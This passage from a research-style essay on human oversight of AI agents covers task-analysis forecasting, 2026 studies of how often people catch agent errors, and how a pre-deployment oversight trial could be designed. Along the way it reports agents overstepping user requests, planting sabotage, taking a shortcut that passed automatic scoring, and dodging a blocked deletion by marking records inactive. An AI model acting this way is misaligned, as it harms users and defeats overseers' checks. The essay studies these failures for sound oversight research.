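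The better keyboard had a drawback. On the old one, the key that ended a call was on the far left, so operators could move the left hand towards it while the right hand was still typing. The new keyboard put that key on the right, near the other keys, so the right hand had to finish typing before it could move there.

NYNEX replaced 12 of the roughly 50 workstations in one busy office. Twenty-four volunteers with at least two years' experience took a two-and-a-half-day course and then used the new machines for their normal shifts. The researchers matched each volunteer with a colleague on the old machines who worked at about the same speed and didn't know they were part of a study. All the calls came from real customers, and the data came from records the company already kept.

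The trial lasted four months and covered 78,240 calls. The researchers analysed 72,390 of them, after dropping some types of call and one operator from each group. The group with new workstations was 8.8% slower in the first month, while they were still learning, so the researchers compared the forecast with only the last three months. Weighted in the same way as the forecast, the new workstation was 0.65 seconds slower per call. At $3 million a year for each second, it would have cost NYNEX almost $2 million a year more to operate than the old one, on top of the purchase price. A company that trusted the model could have avoided these costs before installing any new workstations.

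### How good the forecast was

The forecast of 0.63 seconds was very close to the result of 0.65, but some of that closeness must be luck, because operators differ from one another and even a trial of this size measures the difference between workstations only roughly. When every type of call counts equally, the new workstation was 1.05 seconds slower, and the published analysis implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 2.1 seconds. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the new workstation was slower, and very good evidence against the simple calculation, which predicted it would be about 1.1 seconds faster. The trial was too imprecise to show whether a forecast of 0.63 seconds was more accurate than one of 0.4 or 0.9.

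The models also did much better on average than in detail:

| What the models forecast | How they did |
|---|---|
| The difference between the workstations, averaged over all calls | 0.63 seconds, against 0.65 in the trial |
| The average length of a call | About 4% too short for both workstations |
| Which workstation would be faster, for each type of call | Right for 12 types out of 15 |
| The length of each type of call | More than 20% off for 8 types out of 15 |

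Both sets of models predicted call times that were too short by almost the same amount, so most of the error cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one set of predictions from the other. Errors also cancelled out across types of call, because some forecasts were much too long and others much too short, which left the average about right. Gray and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that NYNEX cared about the average.

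Most of the error for individual types of call seems to have come from the scripts. The models reproduced the filmed calls to within about 3%, but the filmed calls were not always typical of their type. In one, the customer gave far more information than the operator needed, and the operator waited for her to finish, so the call took almost twice as long as similar ones in the trial. A forecast of oversight based on a few scenarios could likewise be wrong because a scenario is unusual, even if the analysis of it is excellent.

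Predicting the direction correctly for 12 of 15 call types is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly any type of call was faster on the new workstation. Guessing "slower" every time would probably have scored at least as well. But someone would have needed a reason to guess that, and everybody at NYNEX expected the new workstation to be faster.

The models also reproduced the direction of the changes from month to month. From May to July, the measured gap between the workstations went from 2.4% to 5.2% and back to 2.5%. When the researchers entered each month's mix of calls, the models gave gaps of 3.2%, 4.2% and 3.1%, even though they assumed no learning. Differences in the calls therefore explained at least part of the variation, which some people at the time took as a sign that operators were still learning and that the new workstations would eventually outperform the old ones.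 Similarly, if a company's overseers catch fewer errors in June than in May, it should check whether the agents were doing harder jobs in June before it decides that the overseers have become careless.

The researchers explain why tests like this are rare. Designers see little point in a model that predicts what they already expect, and they have no reason to believe a surprising prediction without data. Few companies will pay for a large trial just to find out whether a surprising model is right, and NYNEX paid for its trial because it expected a favorable result.

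### Predicting errors instead of delays

A model like this does not include human error. That mattered little at NYNEX because the system prevented many kinds of mistake, for instance by not releasing a call until the operator had entered the necessary information. But an analyst who wants to predict when an overseer will miss an agent's error needs a method that models human mistakes.

SHERPA, short for Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Analysis, is one such method. It dates from the 1980s and comes from the study of safety in nuclear power. The analyst breaks a task into steps, asks how each step could fail, and then considers what would make failure more likely, such as time pressure or poor training. Human Reliability proposes to extend it to work that people share with AI agents. The post gives this sequence as an example:

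1. The AI monitors a reading.
2. It alerts the operator when the reading deviates.
3. The operator reviews the AI's recommendation.
4. The operator confirms or overrides it.
5. The AI makes the adjustment.
6. The operator monitors the result.
7. The supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves.

For each of these steps, the analyst goes through a list of possible failures. Some are errors by the AI, such as inventing false information. Others arise from the interaction between the AI and the person: the person stops paying attention, trusts a wrong recommendation, loses skill, misunderstands what the AI is doing, can't take over in time, or finds a way around the safeguards. The analyst also asks how often the system needs a person to act, whether the AI shows how confident it is, and how hard it would be to resume control.

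This method comes closer than GOMS to what a company needs to know about oversight. It covers several breakdowns that a model of time leaves out, including where and under what conditions they could occur. The post argues that the method is ready to use, but it reports no comparison between the errors an analyst predicted and the errors people later made.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell a good list from a long one. People carry out four of the seven steps, and there are six failures of the kind that arise between person and AI, which makes 24 combinations. Suppose that in a realistic test, overseers turn out to fail in 6 of these 24 ways. The table shows how two analysts might have done:

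| | Warnings | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who lists everything | 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Analyst who selects | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The first analyst could truthfully claim to predict 100% of errors without knowing anything about the job. The second misses one error but helps the company decide where to focus its limited attention, and more than half of the second analyst's predictions are correct. Picking 8 combinations at random would have produced only 2 hits on average. The percentage of errors a method predicts is therefore of little use unless the number of false alarms is also reported.

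### What has passed, and at which level

Earlier we distinguished forecasts of where oversight fails, under what conditions, and how often. Judged by these studies, the methods stand roughly as follows:

| Method | Where | Under what conditions | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with experts | Specific candidates; the training studies don't test them as forecasts | Same as for where | Interviews don't provide rates |
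| Models of time, such as GOMS | Passed for delays in routine work | Partly passed: better at the overall pattern than at single types of call | Passed for average times; no forecast of error rates |
| Workload scores and fan-out | Specific forecasts, but without outcomes to compare them with | Same as for where | At best an upper limit on how much one person can handle |
| SHERPA applied to AI agents | A list of possible errors, with no hit rate or false-alarm rate yet | Names the likely factors | No rates |

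Neerincx's work belongs in the third row because its claim that one operator on a frigate would not cope with a new problem every 20 seconds, though very plausible, is still a forecast. Cummings and Mitchell collected data on people supervising several drones, but they used it to correct their estimates of capacity, not to test a forecast made beforehand.

Project Ernestine is thus the only one of these cases in which researchers made a numerical forecast for a new system and compared it with months of real work. How well the result applies to overseeing AI agents depends on how similar the work is, and parts of it are quite similar. Someone who answers dozens of permission requests a day performs a short, familiar routine, and a model could probably forecast how long it takes. A model could probably also forecast the time spent switching between windows, waiting for tests and finding the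 right file.

The lesson about overlapping actions should carry over too. A supplier might offer the online shop a new review screen that shows the complete change two seconds sooner but the agent's plan three seconds later. If reviewers always begin with the plan, they will start three seconds later. A company can work this out from a description of the screen and a recording of a few reviews, and it should be suspicious of any promised time saving calculated only by adding up the clicks.

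Forecasts that compare two designs are probably the most reliable, because errors common to both cancel out. The models in Project Ernestine predicted times that were about 4% too short for each workstation, but they predicted the difference between the workstations almost exactly. Similarly, an analyst who can't say how long a proper review takes might still be fairly confident that reviewers will have less time for it under one arrangement than under another.

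Judging whether a plan is sound differs from the telephone operator's task of establishing who should pay. The customer supplied that answer, the rules confirmed it, and there was usually only one correct way to proceed. A reviewer has to think of what might be wrong with the plan, and two equally experienced reviewers may think of different things. Kieras considered steps of this kind too coarse to time, and most failures in the experiment with silent defects occurred at this step.

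The telephone work was also unusually stable. Operators adapted to the new machines within about a month, and the difference between the workstations showed no trend for the rest of the trial. An overseer of coding agents may get a new version of the agent within the first month.

Finally, NYNEX could tolerate large errors about particular types of call because only the total mattered, so predicting five seconds too many on one call offset predicting five seconds too few on another. In oversight, the total is rarely all that matters. If a forecast is too pessimistic about the review of small text changes and too optimistic about the review of database deletions, it may be accurate on average, but the team will have assigned its second reviewer to the text changes instead of the deletions.

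## What measured oversight of AI agents shows

In 2026 several research groups counted how often people catch the mistakes of AI agents. None had saved a task analysis beforehand to compare with the results, so we can only ask whether a competent analyst would have predicted what they found. Hindsight bias tempts us to say yes every time. To limit this, a method should get credit only for what its users had already published, or for what anybody could work out from a description of the task.

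### One dangerous request

Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment with Anthropic's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

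Only 143 of the testers refused the command (13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them (89%) and did equally well in short and long sessions.

The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused only 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Those commands were apparently hard for people to catch too, and adding these testers' review to the check would have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943.

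In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Many also let the agent act without asking. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands without a request. According to Anthropic, 62% have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

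### How far to trust the 13.6%

Developers would probably catch more dangerous commands in their own projects than the testers did, because the testers were working on unfamiliar code and had no stake in it. Some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, because a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the ones in the test.

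Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This kept the test realistic, since someone who has found one trap will look for the next, but the result doesn't show whether 14% of people are always careful or everyone is careful 14% of the time. A company could improve oversight by choosing careful reviewers only in the first case.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so we can't separate attention from general caution. Somebody who refused one request in seven at random would catch about as many dangerous ones as these testers did, though this is unlikely to explain the result because users refuse only 3% of requests. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, either. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest to click, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

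The company was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to reverse. A second comparison is easier to doubt because users chose which mode to work in. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who goes back to checking every step by hand when the agent is working on live systems. If many people do this, the riskiest work ends up in the manual sessions, and those sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed them well.

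### What an analyst could have said beforehand

An analyst with one day's log of permission requests could have seen that they are frequent, look alike and rarely matter. Bainbridge's remarks on vigilance and Neerincx's scheme both imply that people's attention to such requests would fade and keep fading during a session, so the grounds for this prediction existed decades before the experiment. The analyst could also have guessed that people would examine plans more closely, because plans come up less often and are easier to discuss.

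Interviews would have led to the same prediction. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful, clicking through prompts they recognised and sometimes, when in a hurry, not reviewing a request at all. This supports the naturalistic researchers, because it shows that people can notice such a habit in themselves. But people who know they click without reading can't say which of their clicks were mistakes, and no interviewee could have supplied the figure of one in seven.

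Earlier experiments wouldn't have supplied it either. The students in Skitka's experiment resisted about 35% of their aid's wrong instructions, and hardly any of the airline pilots in the simulator resisted the false fire warning. An analyst who used one of these rates would have forecast that people would catch either about a third of the dangerous commands or almost none.

Approval can also fail for reasons other than fading attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information, with a few cases involving both. One of the uninformative requests was for permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks like a routine installation but can do whatever the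 file contains. An analyst could tell from the screen alone that even a perfectly alert overseer couldn't judge this request. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often such approvals cause trouble.

### Other errors, other rates

People do much better in some experiments than in Anthropic's. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, although they spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

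A second group used an automated reviewer that let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. If the number of requests were the main problem, this group should have blocked more than the first, but it blocked 53.9%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and argues that a guard that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. Yan's participants spent only about two minutes deciding, so they hardly had time to tire, and the result doesn't count against the model. But the model hasn't been confirmed with real reviewers.

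A third group wrote its own rules in advance on whether the agent could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data. An analyst might well have recommended this, since people can think about such rules calmly. The group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of those actions. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random, but it gives no reason to expect that such rules help.

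The average also combines actions with very different approval rates. Among people who decided on each action individually, 21% allowed the agent to post publicly that they were travelling, while 88% allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would be glad of that call, so approving it may not have been a mistake. An experimenter could raise or lower the average by choosing different actions.

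Dissanayake and colleagues had the same problem with their silent defects. Participants fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another. The researchers had designed the defects and piloted the study without discovering this difference. A careful analysis of what input would expose each defect might have shown which ones were harder, but only if it improved on the researchers' own judgement.

A better display may not help people find errors in finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to its evidence.

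The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so that small gain came only from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. One possible reason is that the new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had reported meeting it, whether or not it had. A designer who asked only what information a reviewer needs would have expected this display to work.

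| What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous command from a coding agent | One request per session | 14% |
| A silent defect in a short program | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| A wrong answer from a web agent | Half of the answers | 54% |
| An action the user hadn't asked for | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |

People caught a far smaller share of errors in the experiment where errors were rarest. Research on vigilance predicts this, but the four studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, the lower three rows overstate the share of errors people would catch in ordinary work, where most of what an agent does is fine.

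### Several agents at once

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied developers who run several coding agents at once. Of the 14 they interviewed, 8 typically ran three sessions. Developers usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. They then missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which window belonged to which task.

The researchers built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention, and tested them with 16 developers. Each developer worked on two comparable sets of six small tasks, one with the tools and one without. With the tools, the number of developers who finished all six tasks rose from 8 to 14, and the average peak number of agents rose from 2.3 to 3.3. They also completed 63% more tasks per minute.

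This result supports the modellers. Cummings and Mitchell reported in 2008 that drones mostly waited because the operator hadn't noticed them, not because the operator was busy. A display that points out which agent is waiting should therefore let one person run more agents, and it did.

It's less clear that the developers supervised the agents any better. Their ratings of their sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly, though a trial with 16 people could easily miss a modest gain. They also finished a task every 2.2 minutes instead of every 3.7. They may have saved that time by spending less of it searching through windows, or by reading less.

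Reading time probably matters. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but people also spent a larger share of the task not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), which suggests that they stopped to read and think. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures. A dashboard that always has another agent waiting could leave no time for these pauses, and counting completed tasks would not detect the loss.

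### A laboratory that checks the method

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists give agents ordinary research tasks and then examine the results and logs. The fieldwork produced detailed cases but no catch rates, and the scientists were deliberately looking for failures, which most overseers have less time to do.

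In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the automatic scoring marked it correct. The scientists found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

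An analyst could have predicted this breakdown before the first run without foreseeing the particular shortcut. A reviewer who looks only at the final number can't detect a wrong method that happens to give the right number.

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looks at a plot of the left and right legs. The legs should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. This is the kind of cue the neonatal nurses had, and a critical decision interview would probably reveal it.

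But the plot can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the legs in the plot will still alternate. An analyst who recorded only Ryo's cue would list this check as reliable. Also asking what could go wrong without changing the plot would give the analyst a chance of finding the gap.

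Ryo's expectations about flies were more accurate than his expectations about agents. He expected an agent with very brief instructions to explore more, and so produce more text, than one with detailed instructions. In a small experiment, the agent produced more text with the detailed instructions and did slightly worse with the brief ones. An analyst should probably give less weight to such an expert's predictions about the agent than to his statements about the data.

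### A forecast without data yet

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine sailor who handles the combat system and would also have to review security alerts, along with an AI's reasoning about each. Systems that decide which alerts a person should see usually go by how risky the alert is or how uncertain the AI is. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the sailor's capacity as constant.

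They propose to estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records. For example, tracking more than 15 other vessels or making three or more manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load. As load rises, the software would handle more alerts by itself and show the sailor only the riskiest steps. It would show her more alerts while outside connections are open, based on a separate estimate of exposure to attack. It would also occasionally send her cases to review regardless of risk, so that she doesn't get used to approving everything.

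The paper presents a design and a worked scenario but reports no experiment, so it adds no evidence yet about how people perform. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such data predict when people review badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Unlike the other studies, the paper states the conditions for a breakdown before anyone has measured it, with thresholds precise enough to be proven wrong.

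### How the four views did

| View | Where | Under what conditions | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | Good: people describe clicking through requests, and experts name the cues they rely on | Partly: people mention familiarity and time pressure | No forecast |
| Heuristics and biases | Good: people accept work that looks fine | Partly: confidence is a poor guide, as expected, but which errors are hard came as a surprise | Measures rates well, but one trial's rate is a poor forecast of the next |
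| Performance modelling | Good for agents left waiting | Good for long, monotonous sessions | Right that a dashboard would raise capacity; no forecast of missed errors |
| Doubters | Few specific predictions | Good: people changed the work by switching requests off | Right that a rate soon goes out of date |

The last point in the doubters' favor is that Anthropic stopped making these requests by default on several plans a week after publishing its experiment. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to a task that many overseers of its agent no longer do.

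The table makes the first three views look stronger than they are. Permission requests were an easy case, because every school could see that people would tire of them. On harder questions, careful reasoning often failed. Rules that people write for themselves did not protect them, a display built around what reviewers need did not help them catch more errors, and the designers of the silent defects did not know which would be hard to find. Nobody had done a formal task analysis in these cases, so they don't show that the methods themselves fail, but a task analysis consists largely of the same kind of reasoning.

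### Should the human check go?

Anthropic concludes that software should approve most commands, as heuristics-and-biases researchers would recommend for repetitive judgements in general. The case is strong for routine commands. The automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, it wasn't subject to fatigue, and adding the testers as a second check would have caught almost nothing more.

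Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the check still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous commands agents attempt. People let through about 86%, so if agents attempted about eight times as many under the new system, as many would get through as before. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions, but this doesn't mean it runs nine times as many commands, and Anthropic reports only about 25% more completed changes among business users of the check. The check's advantage over people is probably real for now, but it could shrink as people leave more agents running.

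A stronger objection is that the experiment compared the check with people who were barely reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article by its engineers, concedes that for someone who carefully approves each action, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted, the check missed about nine, or 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic knew about some of the 52 because employees had refused them.

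In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The check has to infer what the user meant, which she already knows, so there is good reason to ask her, provided she reads the question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

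### Plans, exceptions and final results

If software approves the commands, the overseer still has to judge the plan, handle exceptions and review the result. Passi and Singh argue that this work can't be left to the individual user, and that the companies that build and deploy agents must provide readable records, time and the authority to stop a run. Even then, someone has to find out whether overseers can do each of these tasks.

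Plans look promising, since users often reject them, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans users approve.

Exceptions are rarer and harder than the old requests. The overseer may have been away for hours when the agent gets stuck and calls her back, like Bainbridge's operator, summoned to the controls by an alarm. A warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage an agent had put in their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

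Oversight now depends more on reviewing final results. An engineer quoted by Vorwerck started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three changes for him to review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch, because people judge related actions better together than one at a time. This seems sensible when the unit is fairly small. But Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and a night's work would leave a far longer record. Developers short of time may accept passed tests as proof, as some of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did.

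The automated check also gives the final reviewer something new to look for, because the agent usually tries another route when the check blocks a command. Suppose the online shop's agent is cleaning up duplicate customer records overnight, and the check stops it from deleting them. The agent marks them as inactive instead, which the check allows, and the tests pass. In the morning, the engineer sees a change that deletes nothing. She needs to know that the agent first tried to delete 6,200 records, because that number would make her suspicious. An analyst who goes through the steps of her morning review before the agent's first overnight run could discover that the screen doesn't show the number.

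## How a fair test could be run before deployment

Nobody recorded a forecast before those experiments, so a company that wants to know whether task analysis predicts breakdowns has to run its own test, and the result needs to be hard to dismiss. Naturalistic researchers could reject a trial on students who had never done the job, and heuristics-and-biases researchers could reject a forecast that the analysts scored themselves. Modellers would want to know how long each review took, and doubters would ask whether the result held three months later. A trial can meet all these demands, but it takes a lot of work.

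Suppose the online shop wants to let coding agents work overnight on its website and customer database. Developers will approve the agents' plans in the evening and review the results in the morning. The analysts divide this oversight into 40 steps, such as checking which records a plan would change.

### Making the forecast

The analysts get the list of steps from scenarios, as in hybrid cognitive task analysis, and then interview developers who have supervised similar agents. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) proposes ways to adapt such interviews to planned automation. In a knowledge audit, for instance, interviewers normally ask an expert which major elements of a situation they keep track of. In the adapted version, they ask for the major elements of what the automation is doing. The adapted interviews have eight possible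 themes, too many for one session, so a few screening questions first narrow them to three to five. One screening question is whether people's assumptions are likely to change during the job. At the shop they are, because customers keep placing orders while the agent works. The interviewer would therefore ask how a developer could tell that the agent was relying on old data.

The analysts then hold a premortem to look for failures that the scenarios and interviews missed. People imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. In the procedure that *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes, everyone works alone and should include reasons they would normally consider it impolitic to mention. The leader then asks each person in turn, starting with the project manager, to read out one reason that nobody has given yet, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards,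 the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one session about software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some laptops in the field. It would take hours to run when users needed quick results. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

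Kahneman and Klein both endorse the premortem. It counters overconfidence, which worries heuristics-and-biases researchers like Kahneman, and it draws on what experienced people know, which naturalistic researchers like Klein value. Both also point out that people gradually stop voicing doubts once an organisation has committed to a plan. Participants in a premortem have the task of voicing such doubts.

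The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. In *The premortem*, Collins points out that the 1989 study behind this figure counted the reasons without assessing their quality. Collins also describes a more relevant experiment from 2016. Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, and a panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

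*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Premortems reduced overconfidence about tasks such as predicting basketball results, but people also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams may behave differently. Still, developers at the shop could easily list faulty agents and confusing screens and leave out the mornings when they stopped reading. The leader could correct for this with a narrower second round, in which everyone imagines that a developer has approved an ordinary mistake by the agent and has to explain why the developer approved it.

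### Saving it, and finding a rival

The analysts now define failure. In this example, a step fails if fewer than half of the developers catch an error planted there. The analysts then write down which steps will fail and under what conditions. One entry might read: "In the morning review, from the fourth change onward, most developers will approve a change that marks thousands of customers as inactive, and those who do will spend less than five minutes on it." The trial could show that this prediction is wrong about the place, the condition or the time. The analysts list ten such steps and predict that oversight will work at the other 30. Somebody outside the project keeps the list sealed until the trial is over.

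A different team has to choose the errors, because the analysts could otherwise make their forecast come true, even unintentionally, by planting subtle errors at the ten steps and glaring ones elsewhere. The second team, which has not seen the forecast, prepares several errors for each step, preferably from recordings of real agent mistakes, and draws one at random.

The trial also needs a comparison forecast from people who did no task analysis. Some breakdowns are obvious to anyone, as the tedium of permission requests was, so predicting them is no evidence for the method. Three of the shop's developers could be given the same description of the agents and an hour to talk, then make the same number of predictions. Researchers in Meehl's tradition would probably add a second comparison, a simple rule that predicts failures at the ten steps with the most text to read per minute available.

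### Running the trial

The people in the trial should be developers who will do this work or already do very similar work. They work full days with their usual tools and interruptions, on a copy of the shop's systems. The experimenters place errors early in some sessions and late in others, at random. They also count how many correct changes each developer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

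Planting 30 errors at each of the 40 steps takes 1,200 errors. If each developer meets two a day for a working week, among about 40 plans, questions and changes a day, the trial needs 120 developers. Few online shops employ that many, so the agent's supplier or a group of its customers would probably have to run it. Even with 30 attempts per step, a true catch rate of around half can be estimated only to within about 18 percentage points, so some steps near the line will end up on the wrong side of it. This makes every forecaster look somewhat worse but doesn't favour any of them.

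The experimenters should tell developers in advance that the week may include planted errors, because testing employees secretly would be unfair, but they needn't say when the errors will appear. Developers who expect planted errors look harder for them, so the measured catch rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose developers fail at eight of the 40 steps. The analysts had predicted six of these eight, and the rival group three:

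| Forecast | Steps predicted to fail | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6/8 = 75% | 4/32 = 12.5% |
| Developers, no task analysis | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 7/32 = 21.9% |

Someone who picked ten steps at random would get two hits on average, and six or more only about once in 800 tries, so the analysts clearly did better than chance. The evidence that they did better than the developers is much weaker. Suppose both groups predicted the same two failures, the analysts alone predicted four more, and the developers alone predicted one more. If the two groups were equally good, those five failures would be split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

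One trial of this size is therefore too small to show that task analysis is worth paying for, even when its hit rate is twice the rival group's. Five trials at different companies with the same pattern would give a split of 20 to 5. If the groups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. If the rival group had also scored six hits and four false alarms, a hit rate of 75% would not be evidence that task analysis is the better method.

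### How many people a comparison needs

Forecasts about conditions are harder to test than forecasts about steps. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused dangerous commands about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time late in one. Suppose the analysts predict this difference for one step, and each developer sees a single planted error, as in that experiment. The usual formula for the number of people needed is

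people per group = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if there is no real difference, the trial will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.17 and 0.05, the formula gives

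(0.867 + 0.365)² / 0.12² ≈ 105.4

so each group needs 106 people, or 212 in total to test one condition at one step. Bigger differences are cheaper to detect. Telling a catch rate of 60% from one of 30% takes only 42 people per group.

Rare, serious errors are the hardest to test. If one in 1,000 requests is naturally dangerous and a developer handles 100 requests a day, each developer meets a dangerous one every ten working days on average. For 212 developers to meet one each would take about 2,120 days of work in total. Experimenters can plant such errors more often, but that removes the rarity, which may be much of the reason people miss them.

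A serious error also calls for a much higher standard than "at least half". To show with 95% confidence that developers miss fewer than one in 100, the experimenters would need 299 developers in a row to catch the error. If the error could wipe out the customer database, even one miss in 100 may be too many. A trial can therefore rarely show that oversight at such steps is good enough, although it can quite easily show that it is bad.

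### Repeating it after launch

Three months after launch, the shop plants new errors at the same steps in real work, with a safeguard that removes them before any change goes live. Suppose nine steps now fail, and only four were on the analysts' original list. The hit rate has fallen from 75% to 44%, and the shop needs to find out whether the agents or the developers have changed.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that could help show whether an agent has changed since it passed its test. The tester keeps a frozen copy of the agent that passed, and from time to time gives the copy and the working agent the same sample of live tasks. If their outputs have diverged, the agent has changed, perhaps only because of what it has stored in memory. If their outputs still match but developers catch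 fewer errors, the cause is more likely to be the developers or their workload.

### Nuclear control rooms and medical devices

Nuclear regulators already ask for something close to the middle part of this trial. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review plant designs using its 2012 *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. After a licence applicant has divided functions between people and machines, it does a task analysis. The analysis must cover how people monitor automatic systems, notice failures and take over, and it compares the time each important action requires with the time available.

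Later the company tests the complete design with crews in a simulator that reproduces the control room down to its lighting and noise. The participants should be people like the plant's future operators, not trainers or engineers. The company may not use anyone who worked on the design or took part in an earlier evaluation, and it may not pick its best crews. Members of the test team must not have helped design the plant. The company has to specify the scenarios and the pass/fail measures in advance, and the NRC rejects submissions that only promise to work these out later. If a crew fails one of those measures, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted.

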